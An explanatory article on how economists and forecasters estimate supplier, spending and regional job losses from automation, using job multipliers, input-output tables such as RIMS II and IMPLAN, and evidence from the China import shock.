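# How automation forecasts count indirect and regional job losses

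## How one lost job can lead to others

Forecasters who estimate how automation affects employment usually start with the jobs that machines or software would replace. But employment can then also change at firms that sell to the automating employer, in shops where its workers spent their wages, and in industries that can now buy its product more cheaply. Some of these changes are losses and some are gains. Much of the evidence on their size comes from older events, such as factory closures and competition from imports.

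A *direct job loss* is a job that ends because a machine takes over the work, the workplace closes or a competitor takes the business. All other employment changes that follow, including gains, are *second-order effects*. A headline forecast of direct losses may be too low because it leaves out losses at suppliers and local businesses such as barbershops, or too high because it leaves out new hiring elsewhere. It may also not be a count of lost jobs at all. Some published figures measure *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or assist with, and a job can be highly exposed without ending.

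### One automated job, four channels

In a hypothetical example, a food-packaging plant in a small region pays a machine operator $50,000 a year. The plant then installs equipment that needs no operator. It produces as much as before and still sells to supermarket chains across the country.

A *supply-chain job loss* is a job that disappears at a supplier because the affected firm buys less. *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a car factory that closes, so glass, steel and rubber makers lose orders. The packaging plant, however, is still open and needs as much cardboard as before, so the cardboard maker has no reason to cut staff, and whoever services the new equipment may hire.

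In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) studied 28 industries in 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. When an industry became more productive, employment at its suppliers barely changed. They measured total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labor and capital do not explain, which includes gains from better management as well as from machines. Still, the finding is some evidence against applying estimates of indirect job losses from a plant closure to a plant that automates and keeps producing.

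The operator's lost income can also lead to *spending job losses*, which are jobs that disappear because people with less income buy less. Moretti and Thulin (2012), in *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden*, name haircuts, restaurant meals and medical care as typical purchases. These job losses can lead to more. In Route Fifty's 2015 article *What Will Happen to Truck Stop Towns When Driverless Truck Technology Expands?*, the writer Scott Santens argued, without measuring the effect, that restaurant and motel staff who serve truck drivers also spend their pay in town, which creates other paychecks. Each round of losses should be smaller than the one before, since part of every paycheck goes to taxes, savings and goods from elsewhere, and unemployment benefits replace some of the lost income.

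How much a region suffers depends on where its money comes from. The *tradable sector* consists of industries that sell mainly outside the region, such as mining, manufacturing and software. *Local services*, such as restaurants, shops and hairdressers, sell mainly to people nearby. The Cleveland Fed (2014), a regional branch of the US central bank, describes tradable industries as bringing money into the local economy. If one of a town's two bakeries closes, its customers can buy bread at the other, which may then hire. But the town loses outside income if its car plant closes. Moretti and Thulin find that the tradable sector has only about a third of all jobs in the United States and Sweden, but many of the other two thirds depend on it.

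Automation again differs from closure because the packaging plant still earns money from outside the region. But automation changes who receives that money, so prices and profits also matter.

If the equipment that replaces the operator costs $45,000 a year to finance and run, most of the operator's old $50,000 wage goes to the equipment maker, the lender and the power company, and the plant saves $5,000. If the equipment costs only $10,000, the plant saves $40,000, which it can pass on in lower prices, keep as profit or share with the remaining staff. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of the operator's work the displacement effect, and the extra demand for labor that comes from cheaper production the productivity effect. The productivity effect is proportional to the cost saving. The machines most likely to reduce the total demand for labor are therefore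 what they call "so-so technologies", which replace workers but save little, rather than the most capable machines. Their example is automated customer service.

The town can lose even when the country gains overall. A large saving may still do little for the region, because most of the supermarket customers who pay less for packaged food live elsewhere, and the plant's owners may too.

The last channel is what the operator does after losing the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million US workers who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, while 17.0 percent of the men and 14.3 percent of the women had left the labor force, according to the Bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). These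 figures cover all plant closures, shortages of work and abolished positions, whatever the cause, so they describe job loss in general, not automation specifically.

If the operator finds local work at similar pay, most of the lost spending returns. If the new job pays less, part of the loss remains. If the operator moves away, the region loses all of the operator's spending and another region gains it. However, the operator may have filled a vacancy that somebody else would have taken, in which case the new job helps the operator but doesn't raise total employment.

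Wages and rents also adjust. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Realistic Local Job Multipliers*, describe how a new employer in a growing region pushes up local wages and land prices, and how these higher costs deter other employers. In a shrinking region the reverse should happen, with cheaper labor and premises attracting some employers. The adjustment is slow, and in their estimates for growing regions the cost effects take more than two years to appear.

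### Losses compared with what?

A *gross loss* counts only the jobs that end. A *net loss* is the gross loss minus the jobs the same change creates. Suppose automation ends 100 jobs at plants in a region and 50 more at suppliers and shops, but creates 70 jobs in the same region. The gross loss is 150 jobs and the net loss is 80.

Both figures measure job losses against a *no-automation comparison*, an estimate of what employment would have been without the machines, rather than against the previous year's employment. If the region would have added 200 jobs without the machines but now adds 120, employment has risen, but it is 80 jobs lower than it would have been. Nobody can observe what employment would have been, so every estimate of job losses depends on how the comparison was constructed.

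*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates how many manufacturing jobs the US would have had if China's share of the US market had stopped growing in 1999. The direct effect of that growth accounted for only about a tenth of the decline in manufacturing jobs by 2011.

### What a "multiplier of 1.5" means

Economists often summarize second-order effects in a single number, the job multiplier, but they do not all define it the same way. Suppose 100 plant jobs end and the multiplier is 1.5. If the multiplier includes the direct jobs, the total loss is 150 jobs, of which 50 are additional. If it excludes them, 150 additional jobs are lost and the total is 250.

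Researchers commonly define the jobs multiplier either with or without the direct job. Bartik and Sotherland include it, so their immediate multiplier of 1.4 means that 100 new jobs at a plant bring 40 others. Enrico Moretti left it out in an influential 2010 paper, so his multiplier of 1.59 means that 100 new jobs in the tradable sector bring 159 others in local services. Moretti's definition equals the usual input-output multiplier minus one, as van Dijk (2015) notes in *Local Multipliers In United States Cities*. Moretti's 1.59 therefore implies about three times as many additional jobs as Bartik and Sotherland's long-run figure of 1.5, even though the two numbers look almost identical.

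From here on, figures are *additional jobs per direct job*, meaning the number of other jobs lost or gained for each direct job. A *total job multiplier* also counts the direct job, so subtracting one from it gives the additional jobs per direct job.

| Estimate | As published | Additional jobs per direct job |
|---|---|---|
| Bartik and Sotherland, local, after five years | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Moretti's 2010 estimate, US cities | 1.59 | 1.59 |
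| van Dijk, Moretti's estimate with a revised method | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Economic Policy Institute, retail trade, national | 122.1 per 100 | 1.2 |
| Economic Policy Institute, durable manufacturing, national | 744.1 per 100 | 7.4 |

Even on a common scale, the estimates range from 0.5 to 7.4, and they measure different things. The Economic Policy Institute traces suppliers and spending through the whole country, adds public-sector jobs that taxes pay for, and subtracts nothing for workers who find other jobs. Bartik and Sotherland look at one *commuting zone*, a group of US counties within which most residents both live and work, and their figure measures what remains after local costs have adjusted. Terminology also varies. In input-output work, "indirect" usually means supply-chain jobs and "induced" means jobs that depend on spending, but the Economic Policy Institute's "total indirect jobs"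 includes both.

### The four-part sum

A multiplier compresses several effects into one figure, and it helps to take them apart again. Acemoglu and colleagues did so for Chinese imports:

Change in national employment = direct effect + effect on linked industries + reallocation + aggregate demand

Industries that compete with imports lose jobs directly. Linked industries are those that sell to them or buy from them. Suppliers also lose jobs. Iron and ferroalloy mines, for example, sold 83 percent of their output to manufacturers, and two thirds of that went to blast furnaces and steel mills, so mining jobs are lost when a steel mill shuts. Customers can gain or lose jobs. Cheaper imported parts help a manufacturer expand, but the manufacturer may also lose a specialized domestic supplier that no foreign company can match.

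Reallocation is the job gain when other industries expand and take on the workers and capital that shrinking industries release. It cancels all the losses by definition in a textbook economy that always returns to full employment, but it may fall well short in an actual economy.

The aggregate demand effect covers jobs lost because households spend less, along with any lost because investment falls. Acemoglu and colleagues generally presume that this effect reduces employment, which it can do only if reallocation is incomplete, since otherwise total earnings would not have fallen. They acknowledge in a footnote that it could instead add jobs, because cheap imports leave households with more money for other things, but they treat this as secondary. That possibility is harder to set aside with automation, because the cost savings arise at home and some of the profits stay there too.

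Autor and Salomons did a similar calculation for productivity growth and got different signs. On average, rising productivity reduced employment in the industries where it occurred by about 0.22 percent a year. It raised employment by 0.35 percent a year through industries that bought from the more productive ones, by 0.05 percent through their suppliers, and by 0.30 percent through higher demand in the economy as a whole. The net effect was a gain of 0.48 percent a year. The demand estimate is probably the least reliable, because it is based on the tendency of employment to rise with national output and doesn't control for the business cycle. Ordinary booms produce the same pattern. Without the demand estimate, the net effect is still a gain of about 0.18 percent a year. These figures don't show whether the gains went to the same people or towns as the losses, or whether the pattern has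 held since 2007.

Reallocation may not be equally strong in every period. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that when American farms mechanized in the nineteenth century, labor's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent in about two decades, yet total demand for labor grew because factories and later offices offered new kinds of work. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced US labor demand by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks added back 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and new tasks added only 0.35 percent. They inferred both effects from shifts in labor's share of each industry's income, without observing any machines, so the estimates may also reflect other causes of those shifts.

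Forecasters use different tools to estimate the indirect effects of a lost job. Comparisons between commuting zones capture local reallocation and local spending together, but miss effects on suppliers in other regions and changes in demand that affect the whole country. A *general-equilibrium model* can include all four effects because it represents the whole economy, with prices, wages and spending adjusting until all markets balance, but it requires many assumptions about how fast and how fully they adjust. The simplest and most common tool is the *input-output table*, which lists what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its output. It works well for identifying the suppliers affected, but doesn't account for displaced workers moving into new jobs.

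## Counting supplier jobs with input-output tables

An input-output table divides an industry's sales into two kinds. Some go to other firms, which use up what they buy in making their own products. The rest are *final demand*: sales to households, governments, buyers outside the economy being studied, and firms investing in buildings or equipment. When final demand for an industry's products falls, an analyst can use the table to work out how many orders its suppliers lose, how many their suppliers lose in turn, and how many jobs depended on those orders. Bess and Ambargis (2011), in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, trace the method to work that the economist Wassily Leontief published in 1941.

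### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy consists of freight and vehicle repair. For each dollar of output, the two industries buy the following from each other and from themselves:

| Seller | Bought by freight | Bought by repair |
|---|---|---|
| Freight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Repair | 0.2 | 0.1 |

This grid of purchases per dollar of output is the table *A*. Each column shows what one industry buys. Freight firms, for example, spend 10 cents of every dollar on other freight firms and 20 cents on repairs. The remaining 70 cents pays for wages, profits, taxes and imports.

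Freight has five jobs per $1 million of output and repair has eight. Now foreign customers cut their freight orders by $10 million a year. Freight firms need 50 fewer workers, and they also buy $1 million less freight from each other and $2 million less in repairs. Those cuts cause smaller cuts of the same kind, and the rounds soon fade out:

| Round | Freight output lost | Repair output lost | Jobs lost |
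|---|---|---|---|
| The original cut | $10m | $0 | 50 |
| First round of suppliers | $1.0m | $2.0m | 21 |
| Second round | $0.3m | $0.4m | 4.7 |
| All later rounds | $0.09m | $0.13m | 1.5 |
| Total | $11.39m | $2.53m | 77.2 |

Algebra gives the totals without adding up rounds. If *x* is each industry's total output and *f* is final demand, then output must cover both what industries buy from each other, *Ax*, and what final buyers take:

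x = Ax + f

Passmore (2022), in *Understanding Input-Output Modeling for Assessing Potential Economic Impact*, derives the same equation, with *y* for final demand. Solving for *x* gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. In the example, each dollar of final demand for freight requires $1.139 of freight output and $0.253 of repairs. Multiplying by $10 million and then by jobs per dollar of output gives 57 freight jobs and 20 repair jobs, or about 77 in all. Of these, 50 are direct, so the loss is 0.54 additional jobs per direct job.

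Seven of the 27 additional jobs are in freight, at firms that carried goods for other freight firms and for repair shops. The Economic Policy Institute would count these seven jobs as direct, because it treats every job in the affected industry as direct and only jobs in other industries as supplier jobs. Under that rule, the same table gives 20 supplier jobs for 57 direct ones, a ratio of 0.36.

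### Household spending and smaller regions

The 0.54 is a Type I multiplier, which covers only suppliers. A Type II multiplier also counts jobs lost because laid-off workers spend less. It treats households as one more industry, which sells labor and buys groceries, rent and haircuts. The table gets an extra row for the earnings each industry pays per dollar of output and an extra column for what households buy per dollar of earnings. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

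Type I and Type II job multipliers normally give the total number of jobs per direct job, including the direct job itself. Subtracting 1 from the Type I multiplier leaves supplier jobs, and subtracting Type I from Type II leaves jobs supported by workers' spending. Bess and Ambargis give both multipliers for universities in and around Austin, Texas.

| Area | Supplier jobs per direct job | Spending jobs per direct job |
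|---|---|---|
| Travis County | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Austin metropolitan area | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Texas | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The spending figure grows quickly with the size of the area, because a larger area contains more of the workers' homes and the shops they use. Rzeznik (2018), in slides on the US government's regional model, recommends choosing a region that matches the area workers commute from.

Regional tables are mostly estimates. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) does not produce input-output accounts for states, according to BEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Instead, it adjusts the national table using a *location quotient*, which is an industry's share of regional earnings divided by its share of national earnings. If the quotient is one or more, BEA assumes that local firms can supply all the inputs the national table calls for from that industry. If it is below one, BEA multiplies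 local purchases by the quotient and treats the rest as bought elsewhere.

If repair shops account for 1 percent of earnings in a region and 2 percent nationally, their quotient is 0.5. Freight's local repair purchases therefore fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per dollar, and the repair shops' purchases from one another fall from 0.1 to 0.05. With the freight row unchanged, the same $10 million cut eliminates a total of about 66 local jobs, or 0.31 additional jobs per direct job.

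Much of the supplier spending in a real region can go to firms outside it. The City of Gastonia's *Economic Impact Analysis* estimates that each direct warehousing job in Gaston County, North Carolina, supports 0.13 supplier jobs and 0.17 jobs through workers' spending. The Economic Policy Institute's national figure for warehousing is 0.53 supplier jobs per direct job. The two estimates come from different models, so geography may not explain the whole gap.

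Location quotients also don't account for firms that buy from outside the region what they could have bought locally. Bess and Ambargis give the example of a warehouse that hires cleaners from another region although local ones are plentiful. The model would assign those jobs to the local cleaners, and the multiplier would be too high. IMPLAN, a company that sells a competing model, makes the broader criticism that location quotients understate trade between regions and so overstate regional multipliers, according to *New IMPLAN “I-RIMS” Product Introduced & Available as Alternative to RIMS II*, a notice from the trade association IIUSA. IMPLAN has a commercial interest in saying so, but one would expect the formula to produce an error in that direction.

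### The tools and their published multipliers

The government's regional model is RIMS II, the Regional Input-Output Modeling System. BEA (2025) dates the original version to the 1970s and the current name to the 1980s. A user orders multipliers for a state or group of counties and does the multiplication. According to BEA, the current set combines a national table for 2017 with regional data for 2024 and covers 376 detailed industries. RIMS II counts full-time and part-time jobs equally.

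IMPLAN's software does the whole calculation and lets users change the mix of inputs an industry buys. It also distinguishes nine types of household, while RIMS II has only one.

The third source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' national *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*. For each industry, it lists the number of jobs that $1 million of production supports in that industry and in every other. The Bureau withdrew the tables on February 6, 2026, after finding errors in the underlying value-added percentages, and said it would publish new ones with its next employment projections.

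The Economic Policy Institute built its multipliers from earlier editions of this matrix. It made one addition that matters for automation. The matrix leaves out the machines and buildings that wear out during production, so the Institute estimated the jobs involved in replacing them, assuming that 40 percent of the money goes to construction and 60 percent to equipment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries* covers 179 industries, including these six:

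| Industry | Direct jobs per $1m | Supplier jobs per $1m | Supplier jobs per direct job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle manufacturing | 0.50 | 4.71 | 9.36 |
| Coal mining | 1.27 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Software publishers | 1.96 | 3.80 | 1.94 |
| Truck transportation | 5.01 | 5.42 | 1.08 |
| Business support services, including call centers | 10.99 | 6.00 | 0.55 |
| Restaurants and bars | 13.15 | 6.53 | 0.50 |

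The ratios in the last column differ by a factor of almost 20, but the supplier jobs per $1 million differ by a factor of less than two. Car factories have a large multiplier mainly because they employ few people per dollar of sales. Losing $1 million in car sales eliminates fewer supplier jobs than losing $1 million in restaurant sales.

The Institute's figures for spending jobs need more caution, because its summary and detailed tables are inconsistent. The summary gives 75.4 spending jobs per 100 direct jobs in retail, which can't be an average of the four retail industries in the detailed table, because the highest figure among them is 64.6. For durable manufacturing, the summary figure of 454.9 is higher than the figures for 46 of the 47 industries in the group. The total of 7.4 additional jobs per durable-goods job includes this doubtful figure, and the supplier part alone is 2.9.

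### A closure compared with automation

In the freight example, 50 people lost their jobs because customers ordered less. Suppose instead that customers order as much as before, but the freight firms replace those 50 people with software and self-driving trucks. The trucks still cover the same number of miles, so repair shops have as much work as before. A forecaster who still applied the 0.54 ratio would report 27 further lost jobs, including 20 at repair shops, even though those shops had lost no business.

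In the equations, a closure or a lost order reduces final demand, *f*, and output then falls all along the supply chain. Automation at constant output does not change *f*. It reduces the number of jobs per dollar of freight. It also changes freight's column in *A*, because an automated firm buys a somewhat different mix of inputs, and that change accounts for the entire effect on supplier jobs.

Taylor and Waschik (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, put the output of US for-hire trucking at $432 billion in 2018. Trucking firms spent $266 billion of that on purchases from other firms and $99 billion on employee pay. A shutdown of the industry would end both kinds of spending, whereas automation reduces employee pay and leaves most of the purchases in place.

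Some purchases do fall, namely those that a firm makes for its workers: meals, travel, office space, and software licenses that it pays for by the seat. Spending on machines, maintenance and computing rises. The effect on jobs depends on which purchases replace which. Counting direct and supplier jobs together, the Economic Policy Institute's figures imply the following national employment per $1 million of spending:

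| Purchase | Jobs per $1m |
|---|---|
| Restaurant meals | 19.7 |
| Hotels | 12.6 |
| Data processing and hosting | 8.4 |
| Industrial machinery | 7.2 |
| Real estate | 6.7 |
| Software publishers | 5.8 |

Suppose the freight firms used to spend $8,000 a year per driver on meals and hotels, half on each. Without the 50 drivers they save $400,000, which eliminates about 6.4 jobs at restaurants, hotels and their suppliers. If they spend $500,000 a year on data hosting instead, that supports about 4.2 jobs. The net loss is 2.3 jobs, or 0.05 per direct job, less than a tenth of the closure figure. If hosting costs $1 million, there is a net gain of about two jobs. The net effect may be better for an office that automates clerical work, since the office space and software it gives up supported few jobs per dollar. These figures are national averages from before the current wave of AI spending,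 and they would overstate the jobs supported by computing spending if much of that money went on imported chips.

Input-output accounts treat equipment that a firm buys as investment, which is part of final demand, and not as one of the inputs its industry uses up in production. An analyst who looks only at the freight industry's inputs would therefore miss its purchases of trucks. Bess and Ambargis tell analysts to enter such purchases as a separate change, using the multiplier of the industry that makes the equipment. In a 1986 study of computer-based automation, Leontief and Duchin counted the workers needed to produce the new equipment. They concluded that, under certain conditions, automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

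Assuming constant output is also a simplification. Cheaper freight may attract more customers, so that the automated firms buy more repairs than before. Autor and Salomons list such growth in the automating industry's own output among the effects that offset displacement. An automated firm may also take business from a rival that closes. The rival's suppliers then lose their orders, and the 0.54 applies to them, but the automated firm's suppliers gain orders. If the two firms are in different regions, the rival's region loses jobs much as it would in an ordinary closure, while the other region gains jobs.

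Estimates of the jobs lost when laid-off workers spend less carry over to automation better than estimates of supplier job losses, because workers who lose a paycheck cut back whatever the reason. But IMPLAN, the standard software, does not directly create a multiplier effect for profits, according to a document from the Nebraska Public Service Commission. When automation turns wages into profits, an IMPLAN run subtracts the workers' lost spending but leaves out what the owners do with the money, unless the analyst enters it separately.

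The software can also model automation as a closure without the user noticing. IMPLAN's *Why Candi Recommends Always Using Industry Impact Analysis (Detailed) Events* explains that if the user enters only a number of jobs, the program infers output from the industry's average output per worker and then sets purchases as a fixed percentage of output. Entering 50 jobs lost to automation therefore also cuts output and purchases, as if part of the firm had shut.

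A more detailed type of entry lets the user set jobs, pay, purchases, profit and output separately, so they can compare a firm before and after automation at the same output. The result depends on which of these figures the user knows. IMPLAN's *Industry Impact Analysis (Detailed) Events* gives the example of an imaginary paper mill with 102 workers, $7.5 million in labor income, $50 million in output and no profit. The program assigns the other $42.5 million to taxes and purchases. If an analyst halved the payroll and changed nothing else, the program would assign $46.25 million to them, and suppliers would appear to gain from the layoffs only because the analyst hadn't specified where the saved wages went.

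The guidance on AI in IMPLAN's *Modeling Tomorrow in Practice* (2026) deals with companies that sell AI. Its example is a fictional Tennessee firm that makes AI assistants for call centers and hires 120 people. The analysis adds up the benefits to suppliers and shops from those hires, but it does not model what happens to employment at the call centers.

Multipliers calculated after automation can also mislead. Robison (2017), in *In the Automation Debate, Don't Forget the Job Multiplier Effect*, points out that employment multipliers must rise as an industry automates, and that a factory with no workers would have a multiplier approaching infinity. In the freight example, if jobs per $1 million of output fall from 5 to 2.5 and purchases stay the same, the additional jobs per direct job rise from 0.54 to 0.95, even though no supplier has hired anyone. Robison takes the high multipliers as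 a reason to value automated factories, which may support more jobs than they appear to. This is a fair description of the jobs that would be lost if a factory closed. But it makes no sense to use these multipliers to forecast the effects of further automation, because they would give the largest supplier losses per direct job lost at factories where few workers remain to replace.

### Fixed recipes, fixed prices and idle workers

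Even for a true closure, the method rests on strong assumptions. The first is that each industry's purchases and jobs change in proportion to its output, so a 10 percent fall in output means 10 percent fewer purchases and jobs. Purchases do seem fairly stable as a share of output over a few years. BEA (2019) reports that, when it moved to its 2012 national table, purchased inputs fell from 51.0 to 48.6 percent of output in durable manufacturing and rose from 53.4 to 55.1 percent in nondurable manufacturing.

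Employment does not always change in proportion to output. *An Economic Analysis of the Appalachian Coal Industry Ecosystem* (Jackson, Bowen and colleagues, 2018) reports that coal production in Appalachia fell by nearly 45 percent between 2005 and 2015, while coal employment fell by around 27 percent. An input-output model that assumes a fixed number of jobs per unit of output would have predicted equal percentage declines.

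Individual firms also differ from their industry's average. Bess and Ambargis work through a $10 million expansion of a university in Austin. The standard multiplier gives 240 jobs. When they instead list what the university would buy locally and apply a multiplier to each item, they get 204 jobs, or 15 percent fewer.

Prices do not change in these models either, so when a large employer closes, the models can't show lower wages and rents attracting a new one. They also can't show cheaper freight helping the shops that use it, because they trace effects only from buyers to their suppliers. When a firm closes, leaving out its customers can hide losses as well as gains, since a factory that depended on the firm's product may suffer too. When an industry automates, the models leave out the customers of the more productive industry, where Autor and Salomons found the largest job gains.

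The assumption about workers probably matters most. The Government of British Columbia says that in its model, extra demand for labor adds to employment rather than moving workers from one job to another. When the model is used to estimate job losses, this means that nobody who loses a job takes another one. IMPLAN's *Input-Output Model Assumptions* states that the models do not account for offsetting gains in other industries or places. General-equilibrium models drop the assumption about workers and limit the supply of labor.

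Most of these assumptions push estimates upward, so many analysts treat the results as upper bounds, Bess and Ambargis write. In their example of a tractor maker that lays off 100 people, they suggest a Type I multiplier as the more conservative choice. A Type II multiplier would assume that household spending falls by the full amount of the lost earnings, even though unemployment benefits replace part of those earnings.

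Not all published estimates are this cautious. In May 2025, IMPLAN calculated that 1,700 layoffs at Mack Trucks, Volvo Trucks and Stellantis would lead to the loss of about 11,500 jobs nationwide, or 5.75 additional jobs per direct job. IMPLAN attributed the layoffs to tariffs, so a fall in output is a reasonable starting point. But 900 of the layoffs were temporary. Bess and Ambargis warn that a change must last long enough to spread through the economy, since suppliers facing a brief interruption may keep their staff.

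The method is defensible when the shock is small and local and the period is short. A firm cannot redesign its production in a few months, one plant's orders are too small to change national prices, and laid-off workers in a town with high unemployment may well stay out of work for some time. Bess and Ambargis expect input-output results to be closer to those of broader economic models when an economy has plenty of spare resources. BEA's *Benchmark Update of the Regional Input-Output Modeling System* (2019) recommends the multipliers for "incremental changes to the local economy". Bess and Ambargis advise against using them to model the removal of an entire industry, because a loss that large would change the input proportions on which the multipliers are based.

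This defense has some weaknesses. The model has no time dimension, so it can't show whether the full loss takes six months or five years. If the supply chain takes years to adjust, workers have time to find other jobs and firms have time to change what they buy. AI adoption across many industries would also be neither small nor local, and a 2017 input-output table includes little of the computing that firms adopting AI would buy.

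Input-output tables are more reliable for identifying which suppliers a closure would affect than for estimating how many jobs those suppliers would lose. Studies of Chinese import competition use the tables to identify links between industries, but estimate job losses from observed changes in employment.

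## What Chinese import competition did to suppliers and local jobs

Between 1991 and 2011, China's share of US manufacturing imports rose from 4.5 to 23.1 percent, helped by market reforms and China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The competition hit some American industries and towns hard and barely touched others. Economists could compare them to estimate the effects on suppliers and local employers from actual changes in employment, without assuming fixed ratios.

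Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), compared 722 commuting zones from 1990 to 2007. A zone that specialized in textiles faced much more Chinese competition than one that built cars. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job fell by 0.6 percentage points, according to a blog summary, antidismal's *Employment effects of Chinese imports in the US* (2017). This would explain about 44 percent of the decline in manufacturing employment. The economists' own conservative estimate is a quarter, because it counts only the import growth they attribute to China's increasing ability to export. In the more exposed zones, unemployment also rose, wages fell and more people left the labor force.

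### From 560,000 jobs to 2.4 million

Acemoglu and colleagues then estimated the losses channel by channel. They followed employment in 392 manufacturing industries and 87 others from 1991 to 2011, using a federal data series that covers most private-sector jobs. For each manufacturing industry, they calculated

import exposure = growth in imports from China ÷ (US shipments + imports − exports in 1991)

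Import exposure here means the growth in yearly imports from China as a share of the initial American market for an industry's goods. If Americans bought $10 billion of lamps in 1991 and yearly imports from China then grew by $1 billion, the import exposure of lamp makers rose by 10 percentage points. This measure is unrelated to the task exposure used in AI forecasts.

Imports can also grow for reasons within the United States. If American lamp makers fail because of their own mistakes, stores will buy more lamps abroad, and anyone relying on a simple correlation would blame the imports for the lost jobs. A building boom would raise both lamp imports and lamp employment, hiding any harm from the imports. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's import growth from the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. This predictor,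 which economists call an *instrument*, isolates the growth that came from changes in China, as long as demand for a product in those countries does not rise and fall together with American demand. The industries that later faced the most Chinese competition had not shrunk unusually fast in the 1970s or 1980s, which supports this approach.

Each percentage point of import exposure reduced an industry's employment by about 1.3 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute only 56 percent of the import growth to China's improving competitiveness, so the lamp makers would have about 7 percent fewer jobs. Across all manufacturing industries, this method gives 560,000 direct job losses between 1999 and 2011. It would have given roughly a million if they had attributed all the import growth to China's competitiveness.

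Acemoglu and colleagues identified the suppliers using an input-output table for 1992, before most of the import growth. A supplier's exposure is the average import exposure of its customers, weighted by the share of its sales that goes to each. For example, chemical and fertilizer mines make 15 percent of their sales to producers of industrial organic chemicals. If those producers' import exposure rises by 10 points, the mines' exposure rises by 1.5 points. The inverse matrix from the freight example extends the calculation to customers' customers. The table provides only the weights, so they estimated the jobs lost per point of exposure from actual changes in employment. That estimate is smaller if suppliers found other buyers or kept their staff.

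Including suppliers raised the estimated loss within manufacturing to 985,000 jobs, since manufacturers buy a great deal from one another. It also added 994,000 lost jobs in other industries, for a total loss of 1.98 million. That is about 2.5 additional jobs lost for each job lost directly, close to the 2.9 supplier jobs that the Economic Policy Institute's multipliers give for durable manufacturing. The two figures may be close partly by chance, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the supplier effect runs from about a tenth of the central estimate to almost twice it.

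The totals also depend on which industries the economists compare. When they compared industries only with others in the same broad sector, the direct loss fell to 307,000 jobs and the total including suppliers to 1.27 million. They prefer the larger figures because, they argue, if imports take over the market for women's dresses, blouse makers may expect to be next and close plants early, and a comparison of dresses with blouses would miss those losses. This is plausible, but a whole sector can also decline for reasons other than China, and the narrower comparison guards against counting those losses as the effect of Chinese imports.

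### Suppliers lose, but customers may gain

When imports displace a manufacturer, its suppliers only lose orders, but its customers may gain more from cheaper imported parts than they lose from no longer having that domestic supplier. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated a positive effect on customers within manufacturing and a negative one outside it. Neither estimate was statistically different from zero, and they left both out of their totals. The 1.98 million figure therefore includes losses among suppliers but no gains or losses among customers.

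Wang, Wei, Yu and Zhu (2018), in *Re-examining the Effects of Trading with China on Local Labor Markets*, argue that the gains to industries that buy Chinese goods outweigh the losses. To measure those gains, they count only imported intermediate inputs, the goods that firms use in production. Acemoglu and colleagues counted all imports that compete with a supplying industry. Their measure would include imported telephones for consumers as well as imported circuit boards for an American equipment maker, though only the circuit boards lower production costs. With the narrower measure, Wang and co-authors found that trade with China increased local employment and real wages overall, mainly through industries outside manufacturing that use the inputs.

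The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Outside manufacturing, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the customer effect so imprecisely that their data are compatible with a gain more than twice as large, per point of exposure, as the loss they found for suppliers. Their results therefore don't rule out the gain that Wang and co-authors report. The weak point of the newer estimate is that the researchers have to assign imported inputs to American industries themselves, because trade statistics don't record which industry uses them.

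### Why other local employers did not grow

The 1.98 million also leaves out jobs lost to reduced spending and any new jobs for displaced workers. To capture these, Acemoglu and colleagues returned to commuting zones. They calculated each zone's import exposure as the average exposure of its industries, weighted by their shares of local employment. Economists call this a *shift-share measure* because it combines industry shifts with local job shares. If furniture makers employ 10 percent of a zone's workers and their import exposure rises by 20 points, the zone's exposure rises by 2 points, provided no other local industry faces Chinese competition.

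Each point of exposure reduced the share of working-age people with a job by 1.7 percentage points. The loss across all zones from 1999 to 2011 was 2.37 million jobs. This total assumes that a zone without any exposure lost no jobs, which we cannot test by comparing zones. Almost all the losses were in industries that competed with Chinese imports or sold heavily to industries that did. All other industries together lost only 18,000 jobs.

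That small number is surprising. To illustrate, Acemoglu and colleagues describe a zone with toy makers, shoe factories and construction firms. When toy makers lay off workers, the shoe factories are unlikely to hire them, because they face Chinese competition too. Construction should grow instead, since more people are looking for work. But the laid-off workers can no longer afford new kitchens, which reduces construction. The comparison measures only the sum of these two effects, which was close to zero.

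Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the fall in local spending canceled out most of the new hiring. The results would also fit if both effects were small and many displaced workers stayed out of work. If lower spending were the main reason, local services should have done worse than unexposed factories, which can sell to other regions, but the estimates show no clear difference. The trade deficit may also have limited new hiring. A country that imports more would normally export more too, which creates jobs in other tradable industries, but US manufacturing exports to China were only about a fifth as large as imports from China.

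House prices may have made the local losses worse. *Magnification of the “China Shock” Through the U.S. Housing Market* (Xu, Ma and Feenstra, 2020) estimates that the total effect on employment would have been less than half as large if house prices had not responded to import competition. The same number of layoffs could therefore do less damage in a period with more stable house prices.

The near-zero result is also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for unexposed local services and other nontradable industries runs from a loss about two thirds as large as the loss in exposed industries to a gain of the same size. The data therefore do not rule out that these employers replaced most of the lost jobs.

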